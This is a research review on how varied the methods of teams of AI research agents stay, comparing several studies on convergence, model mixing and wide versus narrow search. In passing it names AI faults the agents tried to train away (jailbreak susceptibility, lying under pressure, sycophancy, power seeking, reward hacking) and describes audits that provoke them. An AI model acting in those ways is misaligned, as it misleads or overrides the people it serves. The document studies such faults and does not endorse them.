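The agents were able to change methods. On jailbreaks and on a fault called concealing uncertainty, they began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Around the middle of the run they switched to preference optimization, which was working better. But the teams mostly moved from one dominant method to another, and there was little sign that agents spread out.

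The apparent degree of convergence depends on how methods are categorized. The percentages above are based on broad types of training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also sorted each problem's methods into seven to ten families taken from its literature. With these finer categories, entropy averaged about half its maximum throughout the runs and declined slightly. Most teams settled on one family partway through, but the teams working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. The reward-hacking team therefore looks completely uniform by type of training but fairly varied by family.

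Some convergence may also come from the problem more than from Claude. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent-written method shared a core idea, which was to train a model to give the same answer under pressure to lie as it gives without that pressure. The human researcher reached this idea without Claude's learned prior, though perhaps after reading many of the same papers.

### Why the two studies may disagree

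The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | April study | August seeding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per team | Nine, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five, on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Starting points | Vague directions | Detailed human proposals |
| Freedom to leave | Agents chose their own ideas | Explicit permission after a fair trial |
| Shared information | Forum and code | Forum, code, literature survey and leaderboard |
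| Workflow | None prescribed | Fixed rounds, each in a fresh session |
| Task | Learning from a weak teacher | Resisting jailbreaks |
| Teams per condition | One | Seven |
| Variety later in the run | No collapse in the directed team | About 0.4 bits in all teams |

The most likely explanation seems to be how specific the starting directions were. An agent with a vague direction, such as reweighting the data, can reject a dozen weighting rules without leaving that direction. An agent given a detailed proposal has to look elsewhere for further progress once it has implemented the method and tuned the settings, and the leaderboard is an obvious place to look. This would also help explain why Wen and colleagues' agents did badly with specific ideas written in advance.

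Permission to leave is a limited explanation because the April agents could also go wherever they liked. Anthropic gave them no instructions about direction beyond the initial suggestion. The August prompt may still have had an effect by stating the option explicitly.

Shared results could have made the August agents converge, which would fit Chen, Tong and colleagues' idea of structural coupling. Every round began with the same survey and ranking, so each new proposal came from a model that had just read which method was winning. The April agents could also read one another's findings, yet the directed team stayed apart. So sharing results doesn't always make agents converge, but a ranked list that they read before every decision may have a stronger effect than a forum.

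The jailbreak problem may also have fewer good solutions. If one family of methods is much better than the rest under a tight computing limit, agents that learn from results will find it wherever they start. Several different methods worked well on the weak-to-strong problem, so the April agents had less reason to abandon theirs.

The April result could be partly due to chance. In another part of the August study, a team's best score varied more between repeats of one condition than between the conditions being compared. If entropy varies as much from run to run, a single directed team and a single undirected team could differ considerably by chance. The August result rests on more repeats, but covers only one problem and one kind of starting point. Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that detailed ideas don't keep agents apart when the agents are free to abandon them, but only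 weak evidence that vague directions keep them apart.

### Groups that write one proposal together

Experiments on group discussion also study what happens when one agent directs others. Chen, Tong and colleagues had small groups of agents, usually three, discuss a machine learning topic and then write a single research proposal. For each kind of group, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, mostly with the model DeepSeek-V3, and used the Vendi score to measure how varied the proposals were.

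The groups could not see one another's work, so if 50 groups wrote similar proposals, it wasn't because they had copied one another. The experiments therefore test whether the way a group talks leads it to the ideas the model usually produces, not whether agents with separate assignments keep to them over days of research.

The leader-led groups come closest to central assignment. A senior agent opened each discussion by giving two junior agents different subjects. In one session on reinforcement learning, the leader assigned one junior agent the balance between exploring and exploiting, and the other the difficulty of scaling up. The second agent kept to its subject, and the final proposal combined themes from the leader's opening message. Agents used deferential openings such as "Building on" in about 61% of leader-led sessions and openly disagreed in fewer than 1%.

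So the junior agents largely accepted their assignments, but the group ended up with the leader's view of the topic. If leaders in separate sessions tend to frame a topic the same way, their groups will write similar proposals, which would support the objection about the coordinator's prior. However, none of the 50 leaders knew what the others had assigned. A single coordinator writing one list for the whole team could avoid that repetition.

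Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that leadership causes diversity to collapse, and that flat groups of junior researchers do best. Their own figures are less consistent:

| Kind of group | Vendi score, all topics pooled | Average Vendi score within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Flat group of junior researchers | 8.08 | 2.76 |
| Leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| Mixed levels of seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 |
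| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

On the pooled measure, leader-led groups came second, well above groups with no roles. The pooled score covers proposals on 20 different topics, so it can be high because the topics differ, even if the proposals on each topic are all alike. Variety within a topic matters more to a lab working on one problem. Within topics, leader-led groups scored 2.29, compared with 3.09 for groups with no roles, and they also scored lower when the experiment was repeated with more random and less random sampling.

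This comparison is also uncertain, because another table in the paper implies that groups with no roles scored 1.66, not 3.09, which would put them below the leader-led groups. Chen, Tong and colleagues report nearly the same figure as 1.66 for GPT-5.1 in a different experiment, so the table may use the wrong baseline. If 3.09 is correct, leadership reduces variety within a topic, but the flat junior groups are also less varied than groups with no roles.

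A separate test suggests that seniority is not the cause. In groups with no leader, agents playing senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than agents playing junior ones (3.02 against 2.89). Whether their prompts were directive or open-ended made no significant difference. The paper's explanation, that expertise narrows a group only when it comes with authority, fits these results if the 3.09 figure is right.

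The results on blind writing, where every agent writes down its ideas before seeing anyone else's, conflict as well. The method should prevent imitation, and Chen, Tong and colleagues report that it gives discussions a more varied start. They conclude that it consistently increases diversity. But in their appendix results, groups of senior researchers who began with blind writing scored 2.67 for diversity within a topic, compared with 3.13 for groups who spoke in turn from the beginning, and they scored lower on all 20 topics. For groups of junior researchers, blind writing made almost no difference.

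With GPT-5.1, blind writing scored 2.53, compared with 1.66 for the standard discussion format and 2.82 for speaking in turn. Blind writing may have scored lower than speaking in turn because agents writing alone all start with the model's most likely idea, while an agent who has already heard that idea has to add something else.

Larger discussion groups increased variety only a little. Going from three agents to seven raised the average variety score within a topic from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen, Tong and colleagues divide these scores by the number of agents and report that efficiency fell from 1.03 to 0.47. That ratio is hard to interpret, because the score measures variety among 50 finished proposals, and each group wrote one proposal regardless of its size.

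### Mixed models in the same discussions

Chen, Tong and colleagues also built groups that mixed models, with one agent each running on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Across five topics, mixing models raised the score within a topic by 34% for experts from different fields and by 15% for leader-led groups, although the second gain could have been chance. It lowered the score by 4% for flat groups of junior researchers, a difference well within the noise. Chen, Tong and colleagues take this to mean that flat groups already get as much variety as they can from discussion.

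A larger test of the same flat groups contradicts that explanation. Across 20 topics, mixed groups scored 3.40 and DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 2.76, a gain of about 24%. The mixed groups were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics.

The difference in sample size may explain part of the conflict. The five-topic test used 25 proposals per topic for the mixed groups but compared them with single-model scores based on 50 proposals per topic across all 20 topics. The Vendi score tends to rise with the number of proposals, so this comparison was biased against the mixed groups. The larger test used 50 proposals and the same topics on both sides, so it is better evidence. It supports using several models to get more varied proposals, but the agents never ran an experiment, so it can't show whether the extra variety would last once they had results.

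### What would settle the matter

In most existing experiments, agents are given a suggested direction but don't have to follow it. A lab could instead enforce the assignment with a program that checks each proposed experiment before it runs and rejects any outside the agent's direction. The agents could still share results, but a good score in one direction would not be enough to make them all switch to it.

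Chen, Wen and Kirchner have already built a similar check. In their sycophancy experiments, a validator rejected any proposal that used a forbidden type of training. One team could use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on any permitted data, and closed at most 4.5% of the gap. A team with no such restriction closed 26.4%. There was only one run of each, but the difference illustrates the risk that enforcement may keep an agent on a poor direction for the whole project. A coordinator would need to reassign such agents one at a time, so that they didn't all move to the same new direction.

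Some evidence suggests that a system can preserve variety without fixed assignments. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studied loops in which a model repeatedly edits machine-learning code. With all three models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, the edits collapsed onto a few underlying mechanisms. Adding a procedure called DAPS reduced the collapse for each model, and in one version of the loop it raised the effective number of mechanisms from about 3.4 to 5.2. The study did not test a team of agents with separate directions, so it does not show whether a coordinator could get the same result across many agents.

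A better experiment would vary three things independently: whether people or an AI coordinator write the directions, whether the directions are vague or detailed, and whether the agents may leave them. For the critics' objection, the most important comparison is between vague directions written by people and vague ones written by the coordinator, because neither Anthropic study made it. The two lists of directions should be the same length, and the coordinator should not see the human list before writing its own.

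With 16 teams per combination, or 128 in all, each of the three comparisons would have 64 teams on either side, enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. At the April study's cost of $18,000 per team, the experiment would cost about $2.3 million. At the August agents' rate of about $4 an hour each for model use, a team of five running for 48 hours would cost $960, and 128 teams would cost about $123,000, plus GPU time.

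The researchers should record both where each agent works and the entropy of the whole team, since agents can leave their assigned directions and still be spread out. In both Anthropic studies, Claude sorted the ideas into families. In a new experiment, people or a different model could do the sorting without knowing which team an idea came from. The teams should also work on several problems, including some where more than one method is known to do well, because if a problem has only one good solution, even well-directed agents would converge on it.

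## How many distinct directions do one model and several models propose?

A directed team can't cover more directions than its coordinator lists, even if every agent keeps to its assignment. The list might come from one model or several. Researchers have compared the two mostly by measuring how similar the proposals are, which is easier than counting directions.

### What one model proposes

Tang and Yang ran the largest comparison of AI and human ideas, covering 155 research areas in 12 fields, including pancreatic cancer treatment, offshore wind power and heavy-ion physics. They gave each system the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a new research idea. They tested five agent frameworks, which are programs that lead a model through steps such as searching the literature and criticizing drafts. The simplest framework was a single prompt. Running these frameworks with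 five language models produced 219,655 usable ideas.

Within a research area, the average cosine distance was 0.554 between two AI ideas and 0.599 between two of the human papers that the systems started from, so the ideas were 7.5% closer together. The ideas were closer together than the papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, they were 0.008 farther apart, which is not a significant difference.

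Most of the variety in the AI ideas probably came from the starting papers. Each area averaged about 74 sets of papers, so nearly all the pairs compare ideas that started from different sets. Ideas that started from the same set could be much more similar. In one example, a single model received five papers on machine learning with graphs, one of which described a polynomial technique. With four of the five frameworks, it proposed a method that used polynomials.

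The 7.5% gap could reflect either heavy crowding or almost none. Suppose every human paper pursues a different direction and any two are 0.599 apart. If the AI ideas fell into 13 equally common groups, identical within a group and 0.599 apart otherwise, their average distance would be 0.553. But the average could be just as low if every AI idea pursued a different direction and they all shared some vocabulary. To limit the effect of style, Tang and Yang had a model extract the research question and method from each text before measuring distances, but some effect may remain.

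Some of the more elaborate frameworks did slightly better than the single prompt, which scored 0.546. Google's co-scientist design, which Tang and Yang rebuilt from its published description, scored 0.563. ResearchAgent, which develops a problem, a method and an experiment in stages, scored 0.570 and closed almost half the gap between the single prompt and the human papers. Agent Laboratory had the lowest score of the five, 0.541, even though its prompt includes a request for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

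A stronger model may not help either. Four of the models were open ones with 8 to 35 billion parameters, much weaker than the models a leading lab would use. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range of the five, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. Its ideas fell in areas where human papers are well cited, so they may have been concentrated on promising topics. But Tang and Yang ran GPT-5.4 only on a sample of papers from 2022.

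Two of their other results are more informative about omission. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that became most frequent in each field the following year, while human papers that cited the starting papers covered 36.5%. The human papers had an advantage because they were published in the same year the keywords came from. About 90% of the AI ideas included a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new research question. If only a new question counts as a new direction, the systems proposed few new directions.

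Rerunning a team on the same problem is a more direct test of how many distinct directions a model proposes, because what the agents read no longer varies. Anthropic's August study suggests that reruns mostly repeat each other. Its teams often chose the same type of training for a given problem, and almost all of them neglected reinforcement learning.

### Asking twelve models instead of one

In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average. Ideas from the same model were 0.550 apart when averaged across the five models, and 0.572 apart for Qwen3, the broadest of them. A large pool with equal shares from all five models would average about 0.566. Mixing models therefore seems to add a little variety compared with the average single model, but the pool would be slightly less varied than ideas from Qwen3 alone.

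Average distance is a poor test of whether a second model adds directions, though. In the example field of 30 directions, model A lists 10 and model B adds three more. If both models propose the same directions most often, two proposals from A concern different directions 77.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for one proposal from each model. The combined list is 30% longer than A's, but the average hardly changes because most proposals from both models concern the same few directions.

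Bisht and colleagues set a task closer to listing directions. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of a published paper and asked for one new hypothesis that went beyond it. Each model answered ten times, without seeing its earlier answers. The study used 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. The table gives the average cosine similarity between hypotheses.

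| Hypotheses compared | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, different models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Using a different model lowered the similarity, but only slightly more when that model came from a different company. On the materials papers, another model from the same company gave three quarters of the reduction that a rival's model gave. A lab worried about sending its research to a competitor could therefore get most of the benefit from its own older or smaller models.

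Bisht and colleagues also calculated Vendi scores for sets of ten hypotheses. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model scored 2.9, and one from each of ten models scored 3.6. On the biology papers, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1. Using ten models raised the score for every paper, but the overall gain was only about a fifth to a quarter.

These scores can be lower than the number of distinct ideas. Ten hypotheses about ten different materials papers scored only 6.5 because they share the language of materials science. Ten different hypotheses would have a Vendi score of only 3.2 if each pair had a similarity of 0.7, the typical figure for different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests on everyday prompts. One model's 2.9 could therefore mean three unrelated ideas in various wordings or nearly ten different ideas on the same subject. The typical similarity may be different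 for scientific hypotheses, but the number of ideas is still uncertain.

The instructions may also have made the models look more alike. They asked for a hypothesis based on a gap or open question identified in the paper, and many papers state only a few. Human readers with the same instructions might choose the same gaps, but Bisht and colleagues did not compare the models with people. They also did not ask any model for ten different hypotheses at once, as a coordinator would.

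### *Artificial Hivemind* and its re-evaluation

The best-known claim that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind*. In its main example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time. The study reports that nearly all the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It also concludes that developers would have to change how they train models to get more varied answers.

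Schaeffer and colleagues checked these claims against 2,150 of the original team's answers about time, from 43 open models, and against new answers from 15 more recent models. The answers did not support the claim of two clusters. In the original team's data, 90% of answers used a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer metaphors. The plot that seemed to show two clusters had reduced the data to two dimensions, which captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because answers about it were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

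The correction gives little reason to expect that mixing models will spread out their first choices. The two sets of answers have no models in common, yet a river appears in 90% of one set and 81% of the other. However, the rare metaphors were already present in answers to an ordinary prompt, so a coordinator that asked for a list and ignored repeats could have found them.

The evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim that models give unusually similar answers. More than 60% of the original pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share that Schaeffer and colleagues found among pairs expressing different ideas. For the models in their study, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as for the original models.

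*Artificial Hivemind* also tested whether different models' answers are interchangeable. For each prompt, it took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models. That number would be one if each model had its own distinct answer, and about 22 if the choice of model made no difference. The models' answers therefore overlap a good deal but still differ somewhat by model, so mixing models could help.

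The argument for changing how developers train models was the weakest. The original team had tried min-p, a sampling method that is supposed to increase variety, and found that it barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is little evidence against other remedies. Schaeffer's team tried rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. With the best rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase could be chance, and they did not test whether the answers were still good.

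Neither study shows whether models' answers are less varied than people's. People have also compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the results.

### Evidence that models differ in useful ways

Models that give similar first answers may still run out of ideas at different points. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) posed 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. For each question, they had each model add ideas to a list until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the longest lists, averaging about 35 ideas, while GPT-4o averaged about 10.

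The models were strong in different fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but less well in nanoscience, while the best Claude model was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. When the five highest-scoring models took turns adding to one list, the list grew longer than any single model's, even when the weaker of the five took more of the turns.

A team of the best models from each of five companies did worse than the best model alone. This team had more varied developers than the successful one. The successful team must have included at least two models from the same company, since otherwise the two teams would have been identical. Mathur and colleagues conclude that a mixture also needs capable members, which agrees with the Self-MoA tests of combined answers.

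However, the scoring penalized weak members especially heavily, because one bad idea ended the whole list. Suppose a model that averages 35 ideas takes equal turns with one that averages 10, and each model's chance of failing on a turn stays the same. Their shared list would average only about 16 ideas. A research team doesn't stop when one agent has a bad idea, so the failure of the five-company team is weak evidence against mixing. The other team succeeded despite this scoring, which is fairly good evidence that its models had ideas to add.

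Two other combinations scored well for reasons that may have little to do with variety. One sent each question to the model with the best score in that scientific field, but Mathur and colleagues chose those models using the same questions, so it was bound to do at least as well as the best single model. The other had five models each propose an idea at every step and another model pick the best one. This did better than any single model, but Mathur and colleagues did not test whether five proposals from the best model would have done as well.

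### When different models talk at length

Turn-taking worked on lists of a few dozen ideas, but research agents may exchange messages for days. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had small groups of agents, usually three, talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The agents kept using new words, but what they talked about changed very little. In the last 500 rounds of the longest conversations, the average cosine distance from the first ten rounds was 0.19. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely. Separate conversations between copies of a model also stayed fairly close to one another.

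Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, including larger groups, different prompts and agents built on models from different companies, but none reliably broadened the conversation. Setting the sampling randomness very high gave one model a vocabulary 36 times as large but made its content narrower. Training a model for diversity made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one ended up repeating different nonsense.

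The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from mixing models, because it had only three conversations for most conditions and corrected strictly for the number of comparisons. The much shorter discussions that Chen, Tong and colleagues studied did produce more varied proposals when the groups mixed models. Those groups had a research topic and a proposal to write, while the agents in the long conversations had no task.

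The narrowing also occurred when a single model continued from its own earlier output, so a lone research agent could narrow its own search over a long project. Experiments might counteract this by bringing in information from outside the conversation. Kong and colleagues interrupted some conversations with random material every 30 rounds, and this did not help, but an unexpected experimental result gives an agent a much better reason to change course than random material does.

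Different models did not all converge. A classifier could still tell which model had written a passage late in a conversation, and the models' views sometimes moved in opposite directions, as when DeepSeek-V3 drifted toward collectivism and Phi-4 toward individualism. A lab might therefore preserve more variety by putting agents that run on different models in separate teams than by having them all talk to one another, although the study did not test this.

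### What a varied group gains from pooling its predictions

Variety can also improve a coordinator's estimates of which directions are promising. If several advisers make different mistakes, averaging their estimates cancels some of the errors. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that of a single adviser. With 25 advisers, this ratio is 23% when ρ is 0.2 and 62% when ρ is 0.6. Adding more advisers can't reduce it below ρ.

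*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 73 social scientists, most of them doctoral students, with 25 language models. Both groups predicted which features of an academic paper, such as the share of women among its authors, are associated with whether it discusses racial or gender inequality. Some questions were about single features and others about how pairs of features combine. The correct answers came from a statistical analysis of real papers. Scores run from −1 to 1, and random guessing would get about 0.

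| Task | People, individual average | People, combined | Models, individual average | Models, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

On the first task, people and models were equally accurate as individuals, but combining predictions helped the people about three times as much. People's predictions were also more varied on every task, by 86% on average. For single features, people kept their lead even when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size. But the difference between the combined scores was statistically significant only on the first task. On the third task, the models' combined score was higher because the individual models were much more accurate.

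The 25 models gained something from one another on three of the four tasks. How much of this gain came from using different models is unknown, because the study had no comparison with 25 answers from one model. Adding people wouldn't have fixed every omission. Only 18 of the 98 participants, people and models combined, identified the share of female authors as a strong predictor of racial inequality, and only six identified the share of Asian authors as a strong predictor of gender inequality.

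The participants also wrote theories to explain their predictions. Between 92% and 100% of the models' theories fell into a single dense cluster, compared with 10% to 32% of the people's. After seeing the correct answers, the models revised their theories more extensively than the people did, but the new versions were still close to one another. The people's theories became about 12% more alike. Shared evidence can make people's theories less varied, and new evidence doesn't necessarily make models' theories more varied.

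### How much mixing adds, and how to measure it better

For a fixed number of proposals, mixing models seems to increase measured variety by about a fifth to a quarter. Bisht and colleagues found an increase of this size, and the gain was similar in the larger test of mixed discussion groups. The gain appears smaller in Tang and Yang's figures. A lab that asked ten models for one idea each should therefore expect only slightly more variety than from ten answers by one model. The gain could be larger or smaller for a coordinator that asks every model for a long list, because none of these studies counted the directions on such lists.

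Changing what a model reads may diversify the proposals more than changing the model. In the materials experiment, using ten models instead of one raised the Vendi score from 2.9 to 3.6, while using ten papers instead of one raised it to 6.5. Much of the increase from using more papers came from covering ten different subjects, which doesn't help a lab with one problem to solve. But a coordinator could give each agent a different set of papers relevant to the same problem, and a fair test would compare this with giving the agents different models.

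A better measure would use real open problems and long lists. For each problem, one list would contain 100 proposals from a single model, and another would contain 20 from each of five models. Specialists who didn't know the source of each proposal would merge the duplicates, count the distinct directions, and record how the count rises as the lists get longer. If the single model stopped adding directions after 40 proposals while the mixed list kept adding them, the other models would be contributing directions that more requests to the first model would not produce.

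The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many directions both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, from how many animals they catch twice. If two models each list 10 directions and share seven, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 7, or about 14. The true total in the invented field is 30. The estimate is too low because it assumes the lists are independent, but the two models tend to overlook the same directions. Lists from people who didn't use a model may be more independent of a model's list, so comparing the two should give a better estimate.

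Counting directions doesn't show whether they are worth pursuing, and judging them without testing them is unreliable. In Li and colleagues' study, raters who didn't know who had written each theory preferred the models' theories to the people's. The AI judge gave higher marks to theories with more causal steps, although the extra steps did not make predictions more accurate. Two senior academics rated a sample of the theories and largely agreed with the AI judge.

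Agents should therefore carry out the proposals before anyone judges them. Each direction would get the same budget and agents, and experts would assess the results without knowing which model had proposed which direction. To save money, a lab could run only the directions that a single model proposed, along with a few shared ones for comparison. If the unshared directions produced good results about as often as the shared ones, the lab would have a strong reason to keep asking several models.

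## Does wider search produce better research?

Crowding may not harm research, though supporters of central assignment, their critics and advocates of mixed populations all assume that it does. If one method is much better than the rest, nine agents refining it could achieve more than nine agents each trying a different one. Researchers have tested this mainly on machine-learning problems, where a program can score every attempt.

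### Variety and medals on MLE-bench

MLE-bench is a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a dataset. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,000 attempts at these competitions by agents built on six language models and two frameworks. An agent wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

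Each agent began by drafting up to five ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded the architecture each idea would use, such as a convolutional neural network or a set of decision trees, and calculated the Shannon entropy of these choices. Agents whose choices had higher entropy tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation between entropy and average score was 0.72.

These correlations don't show that variety helps. The three stronger language models averaged 3.5 architectures in their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for the three weaker ones. A stronger model can probably use more techniques and write better code, so its work could be more varied and more successful even if variety contributed nothing.

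Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a single model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the competitions. The normal prompt encouraged variety by showing the agent its earlier drafts, asking for something different each time, and calling for a simple idea first and more complex ones later. The altered prompt dropped the last two instructions and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts. The share of competitions in which an agent drafted at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%.

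With less variety, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% for agents that always built on their best solution so far, and from 47.0% to 38.6% for agents that used a tree search. About half of the drop came from two competitions on text normalization, the task of writing out numbers and abbreviations as they are spoken. The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to train the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try.

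Variety therefore helped partly because an agent that tried different kinds of ideas was more likely to find one it could implement. This benefit is probably smaller for newer agents, which are much better at writing code. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect implementation to matter less as models improve, but they think variety will still help agents explore.

A second test in the same paper suggests that the harm came from the instruction to repeat similar ideas. The researchers removed all three encouragements to variety and tried five levels of sampling randomness, apparently without asking for similar ideas. The medal rate was between 44% and 46% at every level, about the same as with the encouragements. So there is fairly good evidence that forcing an agent to search narrowly hurts its performance, but little evidence that pushing it beyond its default variety helps. The agents also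 worked alone, so the result applies to a team only if several agents' starting points work like one agent's drafts.

### Breadth and score in the August study

Wider search did not seem to produce better research in Anthropic's August study. Across its ten problems, the teams' best scores kept rising while the entropy of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly. On average, a team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did.

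A team's best score so far can never fall, so it would have risen whatever happened to variety. Comparing results across problems is not much more informative. The three teams that kept exploring to the end closed 96%, 57% and 40% of the gap, while the others closed between 26% and 82%. The problems differed so much in difficulty that these figures could hide a large effect of breadth. The seeding experiment did compare teams on one problem, but the extra variety disappeared too soon to test the value of lasting breadth.

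Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried forcing agents away from obvious ideas. A judge running Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web for earlier work and rated how surprising each proposal was, from 1 to 100. The agents could train a model only with proposals that scored above 60. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% without the filter. On power seeking, the best method closed 41% with or without it.

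The researchers then audited the winning methods. In each audit, one model invented new situations to provoke the fault, and a judge rated the worst behaviour in the conversation. The surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one. The surprising method for sycophancy had scored higher than the ordinary one on the benchmarks, but it did worse in the audit and was only slightly better than no training.

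This filter selects for surprise, not breadth, so a team could satisfy it with a hundred variants of one unusual method. The gain on sycophancy could also be chance, since it comes from a single filtered run.

In another experiment on sycophancy, the five agents had no shared forum and could not read one another's results. Their best score after 150 methods was 17%, compared with 23% for the normal team. Removing the forum should have raised the score if imitation were the main problem. But the forum also carried useful code and results, so removing it could have increased variety and still lowered the score.

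Each figure comes from one run, and the gap is smaller than the spread between repeats of one condition. A team with a forum and a saved literature review but no internet access scored 29%, the highest of the four teams in this experiment. Losing internet access is unlikely to have improved its agents' research. The apparent six-point drop from closing the forum is equally uncertain.

### Local peaks and NK landscapes

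Whether wider search helps should depend on how the parts of a solution interact. Suppose a training method involves two choices, an objective and a dataset, and the current version scores 5. Changing only the objective lowers the score to 3, changing only the dataset lowers it to 4, and changing both raises it to 9. An agent that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 5, a local peak like the ones where Hong and Page's problem solvers stop. An agent that started with the new objective could reach 9 by changing only the dataset.

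An NK landscape extends this example to many choices. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices, and each choice's value depends on K of the others. The model assigns these values at random. If K is 0, an agent can improve each choice separately and will always reach the best solution. As K rises, the landscape becomes more rugged, with more local peaks. At the maximum, K = N − 1, changing one choice redraws every value. A solution then has a 1/(N + 1) chance of beating all N of its neighbours, which would make it a peak. With 20 choices, there are about a million solutions and 50,000 peaks.

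More starting points give a team more chances to find a high peak, but they leave less time to climb from each. Suppose one search in five leads to a peak worth 100 and the rest to peaks worth 70. A single agent with the whole budget would average 76. Four independent agents with a quarter of the budget each have a 59% chance that at least one finds the high peak, so their best result would average 88 if they could all finish climbing.

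If an agent gets only 80% of the way up a peak on a quarter of the budget, roughly the average progress of the August teams at that point, the four agents' expected result falls to 70 and the single agent does better. But if the high peak is worth 140, the expected result is 84 for the single agent and 89 for the four agents. A wider search therefore does better when peaks differ greatly in height and agents make most of their progress early. Copies of one model may also need a coordinator to stop them all from climbing the same peak.

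### Scientists who take the same advice

Simulations on NK landscapes also show that sharing information can eventually harm a community. In a 2007 model by Lazer and Friedman, scientists who often copied successful colleagues improved faster at first but ended with worse solutions because they stopped exploring too soon. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O’Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) builds on that model.

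O'Brien and colleagues simulated communities of 100 scientists, with 20 choices and K set to 5. In each round, a scientist could copy a colleague, ask an AI system for advice or change one choice at random. One version of the AI recommended four of the choices made by a highly successful scientist, regardless of who asked. In communities that used it, scientists quickly became more alike and settled on poor solutions.

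A personalized version tried all 16 settings of those four choices for the scientist who asked and recommended the best one. The community using it did better than any other when scientists asked only occasionally, but it too settled on poorer solutions when they asked often. In that case, a community in which only half the scientists could use the personalized AI did best. The scientists with access found large improvements early, and the others kept exploring after the advice had stopped helping.

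Lost variety is only part of the explanation for these results. Asking for advice used up a scientist's turn even when the advice was useless, as it often was late in the simulation, so frequent users had little time to explore. Real scientists can reject a suggestion and still run an experiment the same day. O'Brien and colleagues also found that frequent use of the personalized AI became helpful on a much more rugged landscape, with K set to 10. The model supports letting some agents in a research team work without the coordinator's advice, but it doesn't show how many.

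### Wider search with the same computing budget

Real research agents also seem to get stuck on local peaks. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The runs levelled off at scores ranging from 68 to 100, and giving them much more computing time did not close the gaps. The researchers had a language model judge which programs took similar approaches, and mapped the programs from its judgments. Each run mostly stayed in one region, which they call an "idea basin".

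Their remedy alternates between wide and narrow search. Four copies of the agent start from nothing, and after a short trial the best one continues alone. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the system starts four new copies with the current agent's files but not its chat history, and keeps the best after another trial. Each copy's trial uses about 6% of the budget, so the three rounds of wide search use about 72%.

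Cai and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks, including packing shapes, scheduling jobs and tracing the source of groundwater pollution. On a 0-to-1 scale for each task, the method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget. On 11 of the tasks, they also tested the two parts of the method separately. Clearing the chat history alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, starting several copies alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

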